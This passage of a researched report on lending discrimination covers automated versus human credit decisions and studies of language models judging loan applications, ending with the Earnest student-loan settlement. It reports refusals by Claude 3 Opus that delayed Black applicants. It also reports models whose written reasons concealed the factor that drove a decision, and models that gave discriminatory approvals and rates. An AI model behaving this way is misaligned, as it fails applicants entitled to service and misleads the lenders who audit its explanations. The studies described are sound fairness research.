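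The evidence about women is less consistent. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) summarizes a study by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang of subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. Women's scores were 6 to 8 points lower than men's after controlling for payment history, debts and other factors, but women defaulted as often as men with the same score, or less often. The default comparison is more useful, because the adjusted gap in scores could come from something in the credit file that the controls missed. In the general population, Bakker and colleagues found almost no difference between men's and women's average scores, though this doesn't rule out miscalibration.

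Replacing a crude credit score with a more accurate model can help some minority borrowers, even if adding race to the lender's model would make Black applicants look riskier. *Credit Scores*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compared a widely used score with a machine learning model of default. The model handled low-quality data better and improved the standing of young, low-income and minority borrowers. Coots and colleagues tested the other change, adding race and sex to a model that already had all of the lender's features.

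## Automated lending compared with loan officers

The audit of the online lender compared its prices with borrowers' actual risk. A lender deciding whether to automate also needs to compare the software with the loan officers it would replace. Software built from biased records may still treat minority applicants better than the people who created those records, because it applies the same rule to every applicant without personal dislike affecting the decision.

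Researchers have tested whether automation reduces discrimination in small-business loans, car loans, mortgages and high-cost personal loans. Their results differ partly because automation can remove one source of discrimination and leave others in place. It can take away an officer's discretion over whom to help, yet still rely on incomes and credit histories that reflect past discrimination. It can also approve applicants fairly but overcharge some of them.

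### Small-business loans during the pandemic

The Paycheck Protection Program fixed the terms of each loan at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll and 1% interest, with a full government guarantee. But lenders received so many applications that they had to choose which to process first.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, compared lenders with different amounts of automation. They analyzed 4.2 million loans made before late February 2021, estimating each business owner's race from name and location. The lenders ranged from small banks, where employees often handled applications by hand, to online fintech lenders, which automate nearly the whole process.

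| Type of lender | Share of its loans that went to Black-owned firms |
|---|---|
| Small banks | 3.3% |
| Large banks | 5.3% |
| Four largest banks | 6.2% |
| Fintech lenders | 26.5% |
| All lenders | 8.6% |

Fintech lenders made 17.4% of the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Factors other than prejudice explain much of this difference. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on loans of up to $350,000, so they made $1,200 on a loan of $24,000, about the average for Black-owned firms, and $5,500 on a loan of $110,000, the average for white-owned firms. Automation made small loans cheaper to process, and online lenders could reach neighborhoods with few bank branches. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to borrow from a fintech lender, but 12.1 points more likely when Howell and colleagues compared firms of similar size, location and industry.

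Black owners might also have preferred to apply to fintech lenders. Howell and colleagues tested this using about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent them to banks and fintech lenders more or less at random instead of letting applicants choose. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan. At fintech lenders there was no gap. Being sent to a conventional lender also made Black-owned firms 5.8 percentage points more likely than others to end up with no loan from any lender.

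Howell and colleagues estimated borrowers' race, which is a possible weakness because Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that methods of this kind undercount Black owners in the same program. However, Howell and colleagues got similar results for borrowers who had stated their own race.

### What happened when 20 banks automated

Fintech lenders differ from banks in many ways, so the best evidence comes from banks that automated partway through the program. Howell and colleagues found 20 small and medium-sized banks that had outsourced their processing to software companies. At banks using one of these companies, Biz2Credit, customers still saw the same website, but software now checked tax filings and eligibility, looked for fraud and made the decision.

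On average, the share of these banks' loans going to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so Howell and colleagues compared the banks with others that hadn't automated:

$$B_{ibt} = \alpha_b + \alpha_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k\,\mathbf{1}[t - A_b = k] + \varepsilon_{ibt}$$

Here $B_{ibt}$ is 1 if loan $i$, made by bank $b$ in month $t$, went to a Black-owned firm. The term $\alpha_b$ captures the bank's usual share of such loans, and $\alpha_t$ captures changes over time common to all banks. The bank automated in month $A_b$. Each $\beta_k$ measures how much the bank's share had changed $k$ months after automation, relative to the month before automation and to the other banks.

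Before automation, the two sets of banks followed the same trend. Afterwards, the automating banks' share rose by about 6 percentage points more than the others'. The effect was still 4.3 points among loans of similar size made to similar firms, so cheaper processing of small loans explains only part of it. The effect was larger in areas with more hostility toward Black people, by measures including racist Google searches and tests of bias. This suggests the software had replaced some prejudiced decisions.

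The amount of the racial gap that automation closed depends on which gap we measure. On Lendio, the 3.9-point gap in completed applications was absent at fintech lenders. At the 20 banks, an extra 6 points would raise Black-owned firms' share of loans from 4.4% to just over 10%, above their 8.6% share across all lenders. But the bank figures are shares of loans made, not approval rates, so they don't show how many eligible Black-owned firms each bank still turned away.

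The 20 banks chose to automate, and some may have been trying to reach new customers at the same time. The sharp rise within weeks of the switch makes that outreach less likely to be the main cause. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, a company that analyzes financial documents for lenders. Ocrolus supplied some of the data, but not the dates when the banks automated.

### Why the government guarantee limits the result

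The guarantee strengthens the evidence of unfair treatment. In ordinary lending, a bank can say it refused a Black-owned firm because of some risk missing from the records, but here the bank would lose nothing if the firm defaulted. Howell and colleagues also checked whether banks had favored firms likely to become profitable customers, or had rejected more fraudulent applications, and neither explained the gap.

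But the guarantee also meant that lenders didn't have to predict who would repay, which is the hardest part of automating ordinary credit. The software only had to apply the government's rules. Nobody needed to train it on past approvals, so it couldn't learn biased refusals as Tenev's models did. It also didn't need to set interest rates or use credit scores, which are less accurate for people with little credit history. The program is therefore good evidence about removing officers' discretion, but it doesn't test whether a model's inputs or prices are fair.

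The rush for loans was unusual too. In normal times, an officer may have time to help an applicant complete the paperwork. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that automation could hurt minority-owned firms if those firms particularly need such help.

Evidence from ordinary mortgages is less favorable to fintech lenders. ABA Banking Journal (2022) reports that in an early version of the study by Bhutta and colleagues, unexplained refusals of minority applicants were more common at fintech lenders than at traditional ones. If loan officers' prejudice had caused most of these refusals, we would expect them to be more common at traditional lenders.

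### Car loans and credit cards for the same people

*Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (Butler, Mayer and Weston, 2023) examines ordinary loans on which the lender could lose money. It compares two markets used by the same people: car loans, which usually involve a loan officer or a finance officer at the dealership, and credit cards, where companies mostly decide by formula.

Dealership staff can affect approval and price. When a buyer applies at a dealership, the lender quotes the dealer a minimum interest rate that the buyer doesn't see. The dealer can add a markup and share the profit with the lender. Staff can also argue for a better deal. *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market* (2021), an earlier draft of the study, quotes a finance officer in Virginia who offered to "do a little bit of begging" for a white customer with a credit score of 706, hoping to get the rate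 for a score of 720.

Car lenders don't record race, so Butler and colleagues took it from mortgage records. They matched credit reports to HMDA data using the year, location, size, type and purchaser of each mortgage. This gave them the race and credit history of about 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017. They counted someone as an applicant if a lender had checked that person's credit for a car loan, and counted the application as successful if a new car loan appeared that year.

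Black and Hispanic applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to get a loan than white applicants with similar finances, about the same effect as a 26-point drop in credit score. The gap was 2.4 percentage points among people with weak credit. It was 2.8 percentage points in the third of states where racist Google searches were most common, compared with 0.9 elsewhere. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher than similar white borrowers, which cost them about $410 on average.

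Butler and colleagues then looked at car loan applicants who also asked card companies for more credit in the same year. Card companies raised limits by as much for minority applicants as for similar white applicants, and the pattern across states disappeared.

Car loans and credit cards differ, so this comparison alone can't prove that people caused the gap in car lending. For example, car lenders may consider the down payment, which credit cards don't have. But if minority borrowers had a weakness that only car lenders noticed, they should have defaulted more often than white borrowers with similar finances and loans. Among borrowers with weak credit, they defaulted 2.3 percentage points less often. Across all borrowers, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The weak-credit result is strong evidence that minority borrowers faced a stricter standard, because the inframarginality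 problem from the Boston debate would usually hide such a standard rather than create the appearance of one.

The measure of success doesn't distinguish people whom lenders refused from people who turned down an offer or gave up looking. Among applicants whose searches failed, though, minority applicants had made slightly more applications than white applicants, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. The sample also contains only people who took out a mortgage at some point. They tend to have better credit than other car buyers, so the gap in the whole market could be larger.

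Butler and colleagues compared people with similar credit scores, so equal treatment by card companies doesn't mean that the companies' inputs were fair. Without controls for credit quality, the gap in car loan approvals was 4.5 percentage points instead of 1.5.

Regulation can also limit discretion. In 2013 the CFPB warned car lenders that they were responsible for discriminatory markups and ordered Ally Financial to pay more than $90 million. The extra interest that minority borrowers paid then fell from 0.84 to 0.35 percentage points, mainly in counties where many buyers borrowed from finance companies rather than banks. Approval rates for minority borrowers did not fall, so lenders had not needed the extra interest to make the loans worthwhile.

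### Mortgage approvals with and without underwriting software

In mortgage lending, software and people often work on the same application. *Racial Disparities in the US Mortgage Market* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2024) compares applications that went through an automated underwriting system with those that didn't. Hurtado and Sakong used confidential HMDA data for 2018 and 2019, which identify the loan officer, and estimated many officers' race by applying face-recognition software to photographs from sources such as LinkedIn. *Essays on Banking and Inequality* (Hurtado, 2024) gives a fuller account.

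The researchers compared minority and white applicants who had similar finances, applied for similar loans and dealt with the same bank and loan officer. In the table, a minus sign means the minority group had a lower approval rate or paid less than white borrowers. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.

| Group | Approval gap without software (percentage points) | Approval gap with software | Cost gap without software (basis points) | Cost gap with software |
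|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −5.4 | −0.2 | −9.0 | +1.2 |
| Black | −5.2 | +0.1 | −6.3 | +1.4 |
| Asian | −4.4 | −1.1 | −8.6 | −2.8 |

With software, the approval gap almost disappeared for Hispanic and Black applicants. The loan officer's race made much less difference than the software did. Without software, for example, the gap for Black applicants was 5.8 points when the officer belonged to a minority group, slightly larger than with other officers.

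Hurtado and Sakong describe the cost gaps as slightly larger with software, but minority borrowers paid less than similar white borrowers without software, and most of that advantage disappeared with it. On a $300,000 mortgage, Black borrowers went from paying about $190 a year less to about $40 a year more. The $190 figure is imprecise. It may also reflect who got a loan, because if officers approved only the strongest minority applicants, those applicants might have earned better rates.

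Lenders don't decide at random which applications to put through the software, and those they leave out may be unusual in ways the controls miss. The table therefore doesn't prove that software caused the gaps to shrink. Bhutta and colleagues studied only applications that had gone through such software and still found an unexplained gap of 2 points for Black applicants. Hurtado and Sakong counted only completed applications and compared applicants with the same loan officer, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

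Even if software removes the gap between similar applicants, most of the raw gap remains, as Bhutta and colleagues also found. In Hurtado and Sakong's data, Black applicants' approval rate was 14 percentage points below white applicants' before any controls and 1.2 points below after controls, with or without software.

### Interest rates at online mortgage lenders

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, examined interest rates on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. These bodies take on most of the default risk, so lenders have little reason to charge borrowers of equal risk different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than white borrowers of equal risk, especially in neighborhoods with large minority populations. The difference cost them more than $450 million a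 year. According to Butler and colleagues' draft, a 2019 version of the paper put the gap at 8 basis points, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 loan.

On mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the price gap was about the same at fintech lenders as elsewhere. It was smaller at fintech lenders for FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancings in 2018 and 2019. Automation therefore narrowed the gap in prices less than it appears to have narrowed the gap in approvals in the other studies. The price gap may have persisted online because a lender can still program its software to charge more where borrowers have few alternatives or rarely compare offers.

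Other researchers disagree about the size of the gap. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021) describes a study from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The study found little or no gap in loan terms at fintech lenders after adjusting for loan size and the factors that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use in pricing. Hurtado and Sakong also found an overall cost gap close to zero for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

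The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Borrowers can pay "points" up front to get a lower interest rate, so a gap in rates can be larger than the gap in total cost. Hurtado and Sakong used a measure that includes points and fees, but they compared borrowers within the same bank and census tract. If lenders charge more in minority neighborhoods, as Bartlett and colleagues found, that comparison removes much of the difference they were looking for.

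### Staff incentives at a British lender

Officers can also disadvantage a group without disliking it, if their employer rewards the wrong result. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie et al., 2021) studied a British company that made high-cost loans and assigned applications to its officers more or less at random. Some officers were stricter than others, so the paper could estimate the profit on applicants near the cut-off.

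In an invented example, a strict officer approves 60 of 100 immigrant applicants, and their loans earn £6,000. A lenient officer approves 70 of 100 similar applicants, whose loans earn £8,000. The profit on each additional loan is

$$\frac{8{,}000 - 6{,}000}{70 - 60} = £200$$

If the same calculation gives only £50 for applicants born in Britain, the officers have held immigrants to a stricter standard. The method avoids the inframarginality problem. It also reduces the problem of selective labels, because lenient officers lend to some applicants whom strict officers would refuse, and those loans show whether such applicants repay.

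Dobbie and colleagues found that loan officers were too strict with immigrants and older applicants when judged by the company's long-run profit. They found no such bias in the short-run results that the company used to assess its officers, so the officers were apparently responding to that target.

A model trained to predict long-run profit would have removed the bias and earned the company more, according to Dobbie and colleagues' analysis of the past loans. A model trained on the company's short-run target would probably have repeated the officers' mistake. Long-run profit also has a drawback as a label, because someone who keeps taking out expensive loans can be very profitable for the lender without being better off.

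## Language models asked to judge mortgage applications

The credit models in the earlier sections learn from tables of past applications. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and avoid biased replies. Nobody gives it a column of approvals and refusals to imitate, so it can't inherit a lender's decisions the way Tenev's models did. (A lender could make the link direct by training a language model further on its own past decisions.)

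The training text may still carry some lending history, since it includes government documents, news and forum posts. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) argued in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* that language models learn from a history of racial disparities in mortgage lending, and perhaps also from racial bias in other contexts. These explanations are hard to separate, because a model that penalizes Black applicants may have absorbed patterns in lending or a general stereotype about Black people and money.

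### Changing only the applicant's race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, the revised paper by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of the experiment. They took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA data. Because the public data omit credit scores, they assigned scores of 640, 715 and 790 to each application and labeled the applicant Black or white, which produced six versions of each. They gave the model the score and race along with the applicant's income, debts, loan size, property value and state, then asked it whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge, between 3% and 10%.

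They estimated the effect of the label with a linear regression:

$$y_{im} = \beta_S S_{im} + \beta_B B_{im} + \phi_i + u_{im}$$

Here $y_{im}$ is the model's answer for version $m$ of application $i$, $S$ is the credit score in units of 61 points (one standard deviation), $B$ is 1 if the label is Black, and $u$ is the remaining error. $\phi_i$ is a separate baseline for each application, so the regression compares only versions of the same application. The omitted-variable objection to the Boston study doesn't apply here, because the researchers wrote everything the model saw.

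GPT-4 Turbo, the main model in the study, had an approval rate 8.5 percentage points lower for applications labeled Black and set their interest rates 35 basis points higher. A 61-point rise in credit score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the label had the same effect on approvals as losing about 120 points of credit score (61 × 8.5/4.3). Its effect on interest rates was the same as losing about 30 points.

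The 120-point figure exaggerates the contrast, because this model's approvals hardly depended on credit scores. It approved 96% of the applications labeled white, so better scores could raise that rate only slightly. The gaps of 8.5 percentage points and 35 basis points are easier to interpret.

The gaps were larger for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. On a $334,000 mortgage, that rate gap would cost the borrower about $35,700 over 30 years. The label also mattered more for applicants with high debts or small down payments.

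Bowen and colleagues ran the same test on seven other models in April 2024.

| Model | Approved, labeled white | Approved, labeled Black | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
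| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 24 |

On average across the models, applicants labeled Black would have needed credit scores about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. But the models differed so much that these averages describe few of them. Newer or larger models were not reliably fairer. GPT-4 treated the groups almost equally, but its successor GPT-4 Turbo did not, and Claude 3 Opus had a bigger approval gap than the smaller Sonnet. The Llama models approved nearly everyone but still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, a disparity that approval rates alone would have missed.

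Claude 3 Opus often refused to answer, sometimes explaining that race should play no part in lending. Even after up to ten attempts, it gave a usable reply to only 74% of applications labeled Black, compared with nearly every application labeled white. If a lender used such a model, a safeguard meant to protect Black applicants would make them wait longer or send them to manual review.

Lenders are unlikely to put an applicant's race in the prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also signaled it indirectly to GPT-4 Turbo. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised interest rates by 10 basis points. In another version, each application named the city with either the largest or the smallest Black share of residents in its state. Naming the city with the largest share raised interest rates by 6 basis points but had no clear effect on approvals. City was often a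 weak signal of race, since the two cities' Black shares differed by less than 5 percentage points in twelve states. Names and cities can also suggest income or social class, so these gaps may not be entirely due to race.

### Telling the model to be unbiased

A lender can't easily retrain a commercial language model, but it can change the instructions. Before each question, Bowen and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap but only 30% of the rate gap.

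This is a large effect for a one-sentence instruction, but the test covered only one model and only applications that stated the applicant's race. That is the easiest case, because the prompt states the information to ignore. The instruction might work less well when a name or a city merely suggests the applicant's race.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) warn against relying on instructions. They tested five open models available in July 2024, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. When they changed only the applicant's race in 197 simulated mortgage applications, the models charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points more on average. The result depended heavily on the prompt. When the application contained only a credit score and the applicant's race, one model, Command R, charged Black applicants 97 basis points less.

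Cook and Kazinnik then looked inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers fed in pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white" and recorded how the activations changed. When one of the models, Mistral, was asked to set an interest rate, the activations differed in the early layers as well as the last ones. The researchers concluded that the bias is deeply embedded and that an instruction may mask it without removing it.

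The researchers who found where the model represents race did not test the "no bias" sentence, so their finding doesn't show how well such an instruction works. If the sentence closed the racial gap on every application a lender received, the hidden representation would harm nobody. The danger is that an instruction could work in the lender's tests and fail on applications unlike the ones tested.

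As an alternative, Cook and Kazinnik altered the activations directly by adding or subtracting a multiple of the racial difference. This cut the rate gap by about a third on average and by about 70% at most. They chose the multiple that worked best on the same applications they reported results for, so it may do worse on new ones. They also adjusted the activations for one racial group at a time. In one example, the gap closed because the model began treating white applicants as it had treated Black ones. A lender using the method would need to know each applicant's race and process the groups differently, which would probably count as disparate treatment.

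### Even-handed decisions with a racial signal inside the model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied models that seemed fair without any special instruction. The two economists work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except for the applicant's name, which was associated with white Americans in one and Black Americans in the other. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google.

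Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the white-associated name and 10 in favor of the Black-associated name. That is few enough to rule out even the 1.3-point gap that names produced in GPT-4 Turbo. Gemma was about equally confident in its decisions for both groups.

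Its activations still differed. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference at each layer $l$:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

Here $h^l_{i,B}$ and $h^l_{i,W}$ are the activations for the two applications in pair $i$. The difference between them grew from layer to layer and then almost vanished in the last one, just before the model produced its output.

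To see whether this difference could affect decisions, they added it to the activations of individual applications, a technique called steering:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + \alpha\mu^l$$

The researchers took 32 applications with white-associated names that Gemma had approved and shifted the model's activations toward the pattern for Black-associated names. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. With $\alpha = 40$ in the middle layers, nearly all the approvals became refusals.

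Tripathy and Buckmann call the hidden signal "causal" because changing the activations changes the decision. The term doesn't imply that the applicants' names caused the original decisions, and they almost never did.

The strength of the push matters too, because a strong push can change the activations more than any applicant's name would. Suppose a layer used only two numbers, with values of (10, 4) for a white-associated name and (10.1, 3.9) for a Black-associated one. The difference is (0.1, −0.1), and adding 40 times that to the first pair gives (14, 0), which is unlike either original. In Gemma, the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so a strength of 40 changed them by roughly 40%.

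As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting differences flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests the effect involves race and not just any change of name. But these differences were also much smaller, so the push was probably weaker. Comparing pushes of equal size would be a better test.

Steering applications toward the white pattern turned hardly any refusals into approvals. A second model, Qwen2.5 14B, also made even-handed decisions, but steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names. A third, Llama 3.1 8B, stopped giving coherent answers when steered. The researchers also found that prompts with no explicit instruction to discriminate could make Gemma approve fewer applicants with Black-associated names. This supports their advice to test more than one prompt, since a lender that rewords its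 instructions can't assume an earlier audit still applies.

### Results from newer models

Most of these models are old, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. Bowen and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and Gemma 3 dates from 2025. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave language models pairs of résumés that differed by race. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favored white candidates by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 favored Black candidates by less than a point, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

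In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 synthetic loan applications to seven language models, mostly from 2025. They looked for details that changed a model's decision but were not among the reasons it wrote down. Five models favored women by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often than otherwise similar applicants, and QwQ-32B favored minority-sounding names by about 2 points. Two of the applications differed only in a sentence about religion. For one, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the debt ratio was a decisive problem, and for the other, that good credit outweighed it. A lender that checked only the written explanations would have found an ordinary financial reason for both decisions.

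Some models also favored applicants with better English or a more formal writing style, by 2 to 5 points. These preferences could disadvantage immigrants even when a model favors minority names. However, another language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than the detail being tested.

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, to rate applications for a $10,000 personal loan from 0 to 100. The applicants had identical finances but differed in race, sex, age, citizenship and education. On average, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants, and women scored 0.53 points higher than men. Fourteen of the models favored Black applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 favored white applicants. White men without degrees had the lowest average score, 75.9,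 about 3 points below Black women with degrees.

These gaps are small, and a one-point difference in rating changes the decision only for applicants near the lender's cut-off. Chupilkin used a single financial profile, so the test can't show whether the gap grows for weaker applicants, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. The change of direction since 2024 may partly reflect differences between the tasks, which could be checked by running Bowen and colleagues' 1,000 mortgage applications through current models. If the reversal is real, it is still disparate treatment, with a different group disadvantaged.

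### How lenders use language models

There is little evidence that lenders let language models approve or refuse loans. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use general-purpose models for underwriting, and Cook and Kazinnik say that doing so is not standard practice. Tripathy and Buckmann say that language models usually predict default less well than established methods when the data are in tables. Language models are more likely to be used to extract information from documents for a conventional model or a loan officer. Surveys cited by Bowen and colleagues found that 75–80% of financial firms use AI, but that includes uses such as fraud detection and customer service.

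Mortgage companies have begun using language models to assist loan officers, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Some of the researchers work for Tidalwave, a company in the mortgage business. The team built a test from questions users had asked a loan assistant already in service, such as which deposits on a bank statement are unusually large. The best unmodified model scored 80.8% on a measure of accuracy that gives partial credit.

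The researchers also inserted deposits from people and companies with different names and asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin". Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. They flagged 92.4% of deposits with names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but only 52.9% when the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters, which is probably closer to how they would appear on a US bank statement.

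The word "could" encourages a broad answer, and flagging a deposit is not the same as refusing a loan, but a loan officer may respond to a flag by asking for more documents. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often cite incomplete or unverifiable information when they refuse Hispanic and Asian applicants. An assistant that questions more of these applicants' deposits could therefore add to such refusals, even if it makes no credit decisions itself.

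An audit of final decisions could miss this kind of burden. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees of language models and found that cues about a candidate's identity led to unequal requests for investigation even when hiring rates looked balanced.

### Lending history or wider stereotypes

The experiments show that some language models treated Black applicants worse, but they are weak evidence that the models inherited this from lending records. Language models seem to have learned something about how lenders work. When Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real loans with true credit scores and no mention of race, its interest rates correlated with those the lenders had charged. An earlier version of their paper also reported that the model agreed with lenders on 92.3% of approvals. That figure means little, because lenders had approved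 about 92% of the applications, and a model that approved everyone would have matched them almost as often.

The same 1,000 loans count against direct inheritance of recent lenders' behavior.

| | Extra interest for Black borrowers (basis points) | After adjusting for credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not stated | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 68 | 43 |

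When the prompt left out the borrower's race, the model behaved much like the lenders, and neither adjusted gap was large enough to rule out chance. Stating the race added a penalty that the lenders' prices didn't include. That penalty could come from text about older, harsher lending, or equally from text unrelated to loans.

Bowen and colleagues add that Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, so the penalty would not have been profitable. Their sample is too small to establish this, because the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points and only about 10% of the borrowers fell behind.

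The approval gap is larger for risky applicants, but that doesn't show where the penalty comes from either. As in Boston, a fixed penalty from any source would cause more denials among risky applicants than among safer ones.

Other results fit a general stereotype better. Cook and Kazinnik told Mistral to act as a loan officer of a particular race. Given only a credit score to judge by, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants when acting as a white officer, and 37 basis points less when acting as a Black officer. If the model used race as a fixed signal of risk, changing the officer's race should not reverse the gap. The pattern also differs from real lending, where minority loan officers tend to charge minority borrowers more, according to a study they cite. The model may have been reproducing a popular idea that people favor their own group. Cook and Kazinnik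 see signs of something like prejudice, though they say they can't cleanly separate it from learned statistical links between race and credit.

The direction of the bias also varies in ways that lending history can't easily explain. The models Chupilkin tested favored Black applicants for jobs and rented homes as well as for loans, which suggests a general tendency rather than one specific to credit. This tendency may come from developers' later training, although Chupilkin leaves the cause open. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve training two otherwise identical models, one of them without any text about lending, and comparing how they treat the same applications.

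## The Earnest student-loan settlement and the law on unequal outcomes

Massachusetts accused Earnest, which makes and refinances private student loans, of doing something similar to the lender Tenev simulated, which built a model from biased decisions. Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and change how it builds and tests its models, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations, which no court has tested, and did not admit to breaking any law.

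Part of the case relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that covers neutral rules with unequal effects. Since the settlement, several federal agencies have stopped enforcing that doctrine in lending, but some states still enforce it.

### What Massachusetts alleged

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which is the settlement, sets out the state's allegations. Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015 and at first scored applicants with a scorecard, a model that adds up points for each feature. Staff chose features and weights that they expected to predict default. The state alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether they did.

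Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendation on both approval and price. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve each exception, but in practice underwriters used their own discretion. They had a five-page list of factors to consider and no instructions for weighing them. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the rate based on their score was higher. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. Earnest had no set way of recording why an underwriter made an exception.

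The scorecard also included the cohort default rate, a federal figure for the average loan default rate at each college, so applicants gained or lost points based on how others from their college had repaid their loans. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest removed the variable from the refinancing model on September 13, 2017.

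In 2019 Earnest began making new student loans in addition to refinancing. The state alleged that Earnest designed the model for the new loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model could preserve the effect of the old overrides and the college variable after the company stopped using them. Tenev's models reproduced added bias through features such as county, and Earnest's could have used school rank or type of degree in the same way. But the state published no figures on the size of the gaps or on how closely the new model followed the old decisions, so even if every allegation is true, the case is weak evidence about how much bias lenders' models inherit.

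Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused any non-citizen without a green card, before scoring the application or considering whether the person could repay.

The state also alleged that Earnest gave some rejected applicants the wrong reasons. Staff had to choose up to three reasons from a menu, and some versions left out college variables that the models used. If the true reason was missing, staff picked another one. Someone who lost points because of a college's default rate would have had no way to find out. The false reasons could also have misled an analyst studying Earnest's lending records, since they look the same as true ones in the data.

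### What Earnest agreed to do

The $2.5 million goes to the state. The attorney general may use it to compensate borrowers but doesn't have to.

Earnest also agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and school rank in any model, and to end the automatic refusals based on immigration status. It must test its models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. A new internal team oversees the testing, and staff can report concerns to it without being punished. Earnest's refusal letters must give specific and accurate reasons.

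For each model, Earnest must record the training method, the training data, the settings, the dates of use and the test results. For each application, it must record the features, the model's prediction, how staff used the prediction and the final decision. If the applicant took the loan, Earnest must also record the loan's price and repayment history. The company had up to about 11 months to review its compliance, fix any problems and report to the state, and then had to report annually for three years.

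The record-keeping may matter more than the ban on two variables, because a model could reach a similar result through other features, and only testing would reveal that. With the new records, Earnest or the state could compare predicted and actual defaults in each group and see when an underwriter departed from the model. However, most of these tests would have to rely on estimates of race, and the records can't show how refused applicants would have repaid.

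### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

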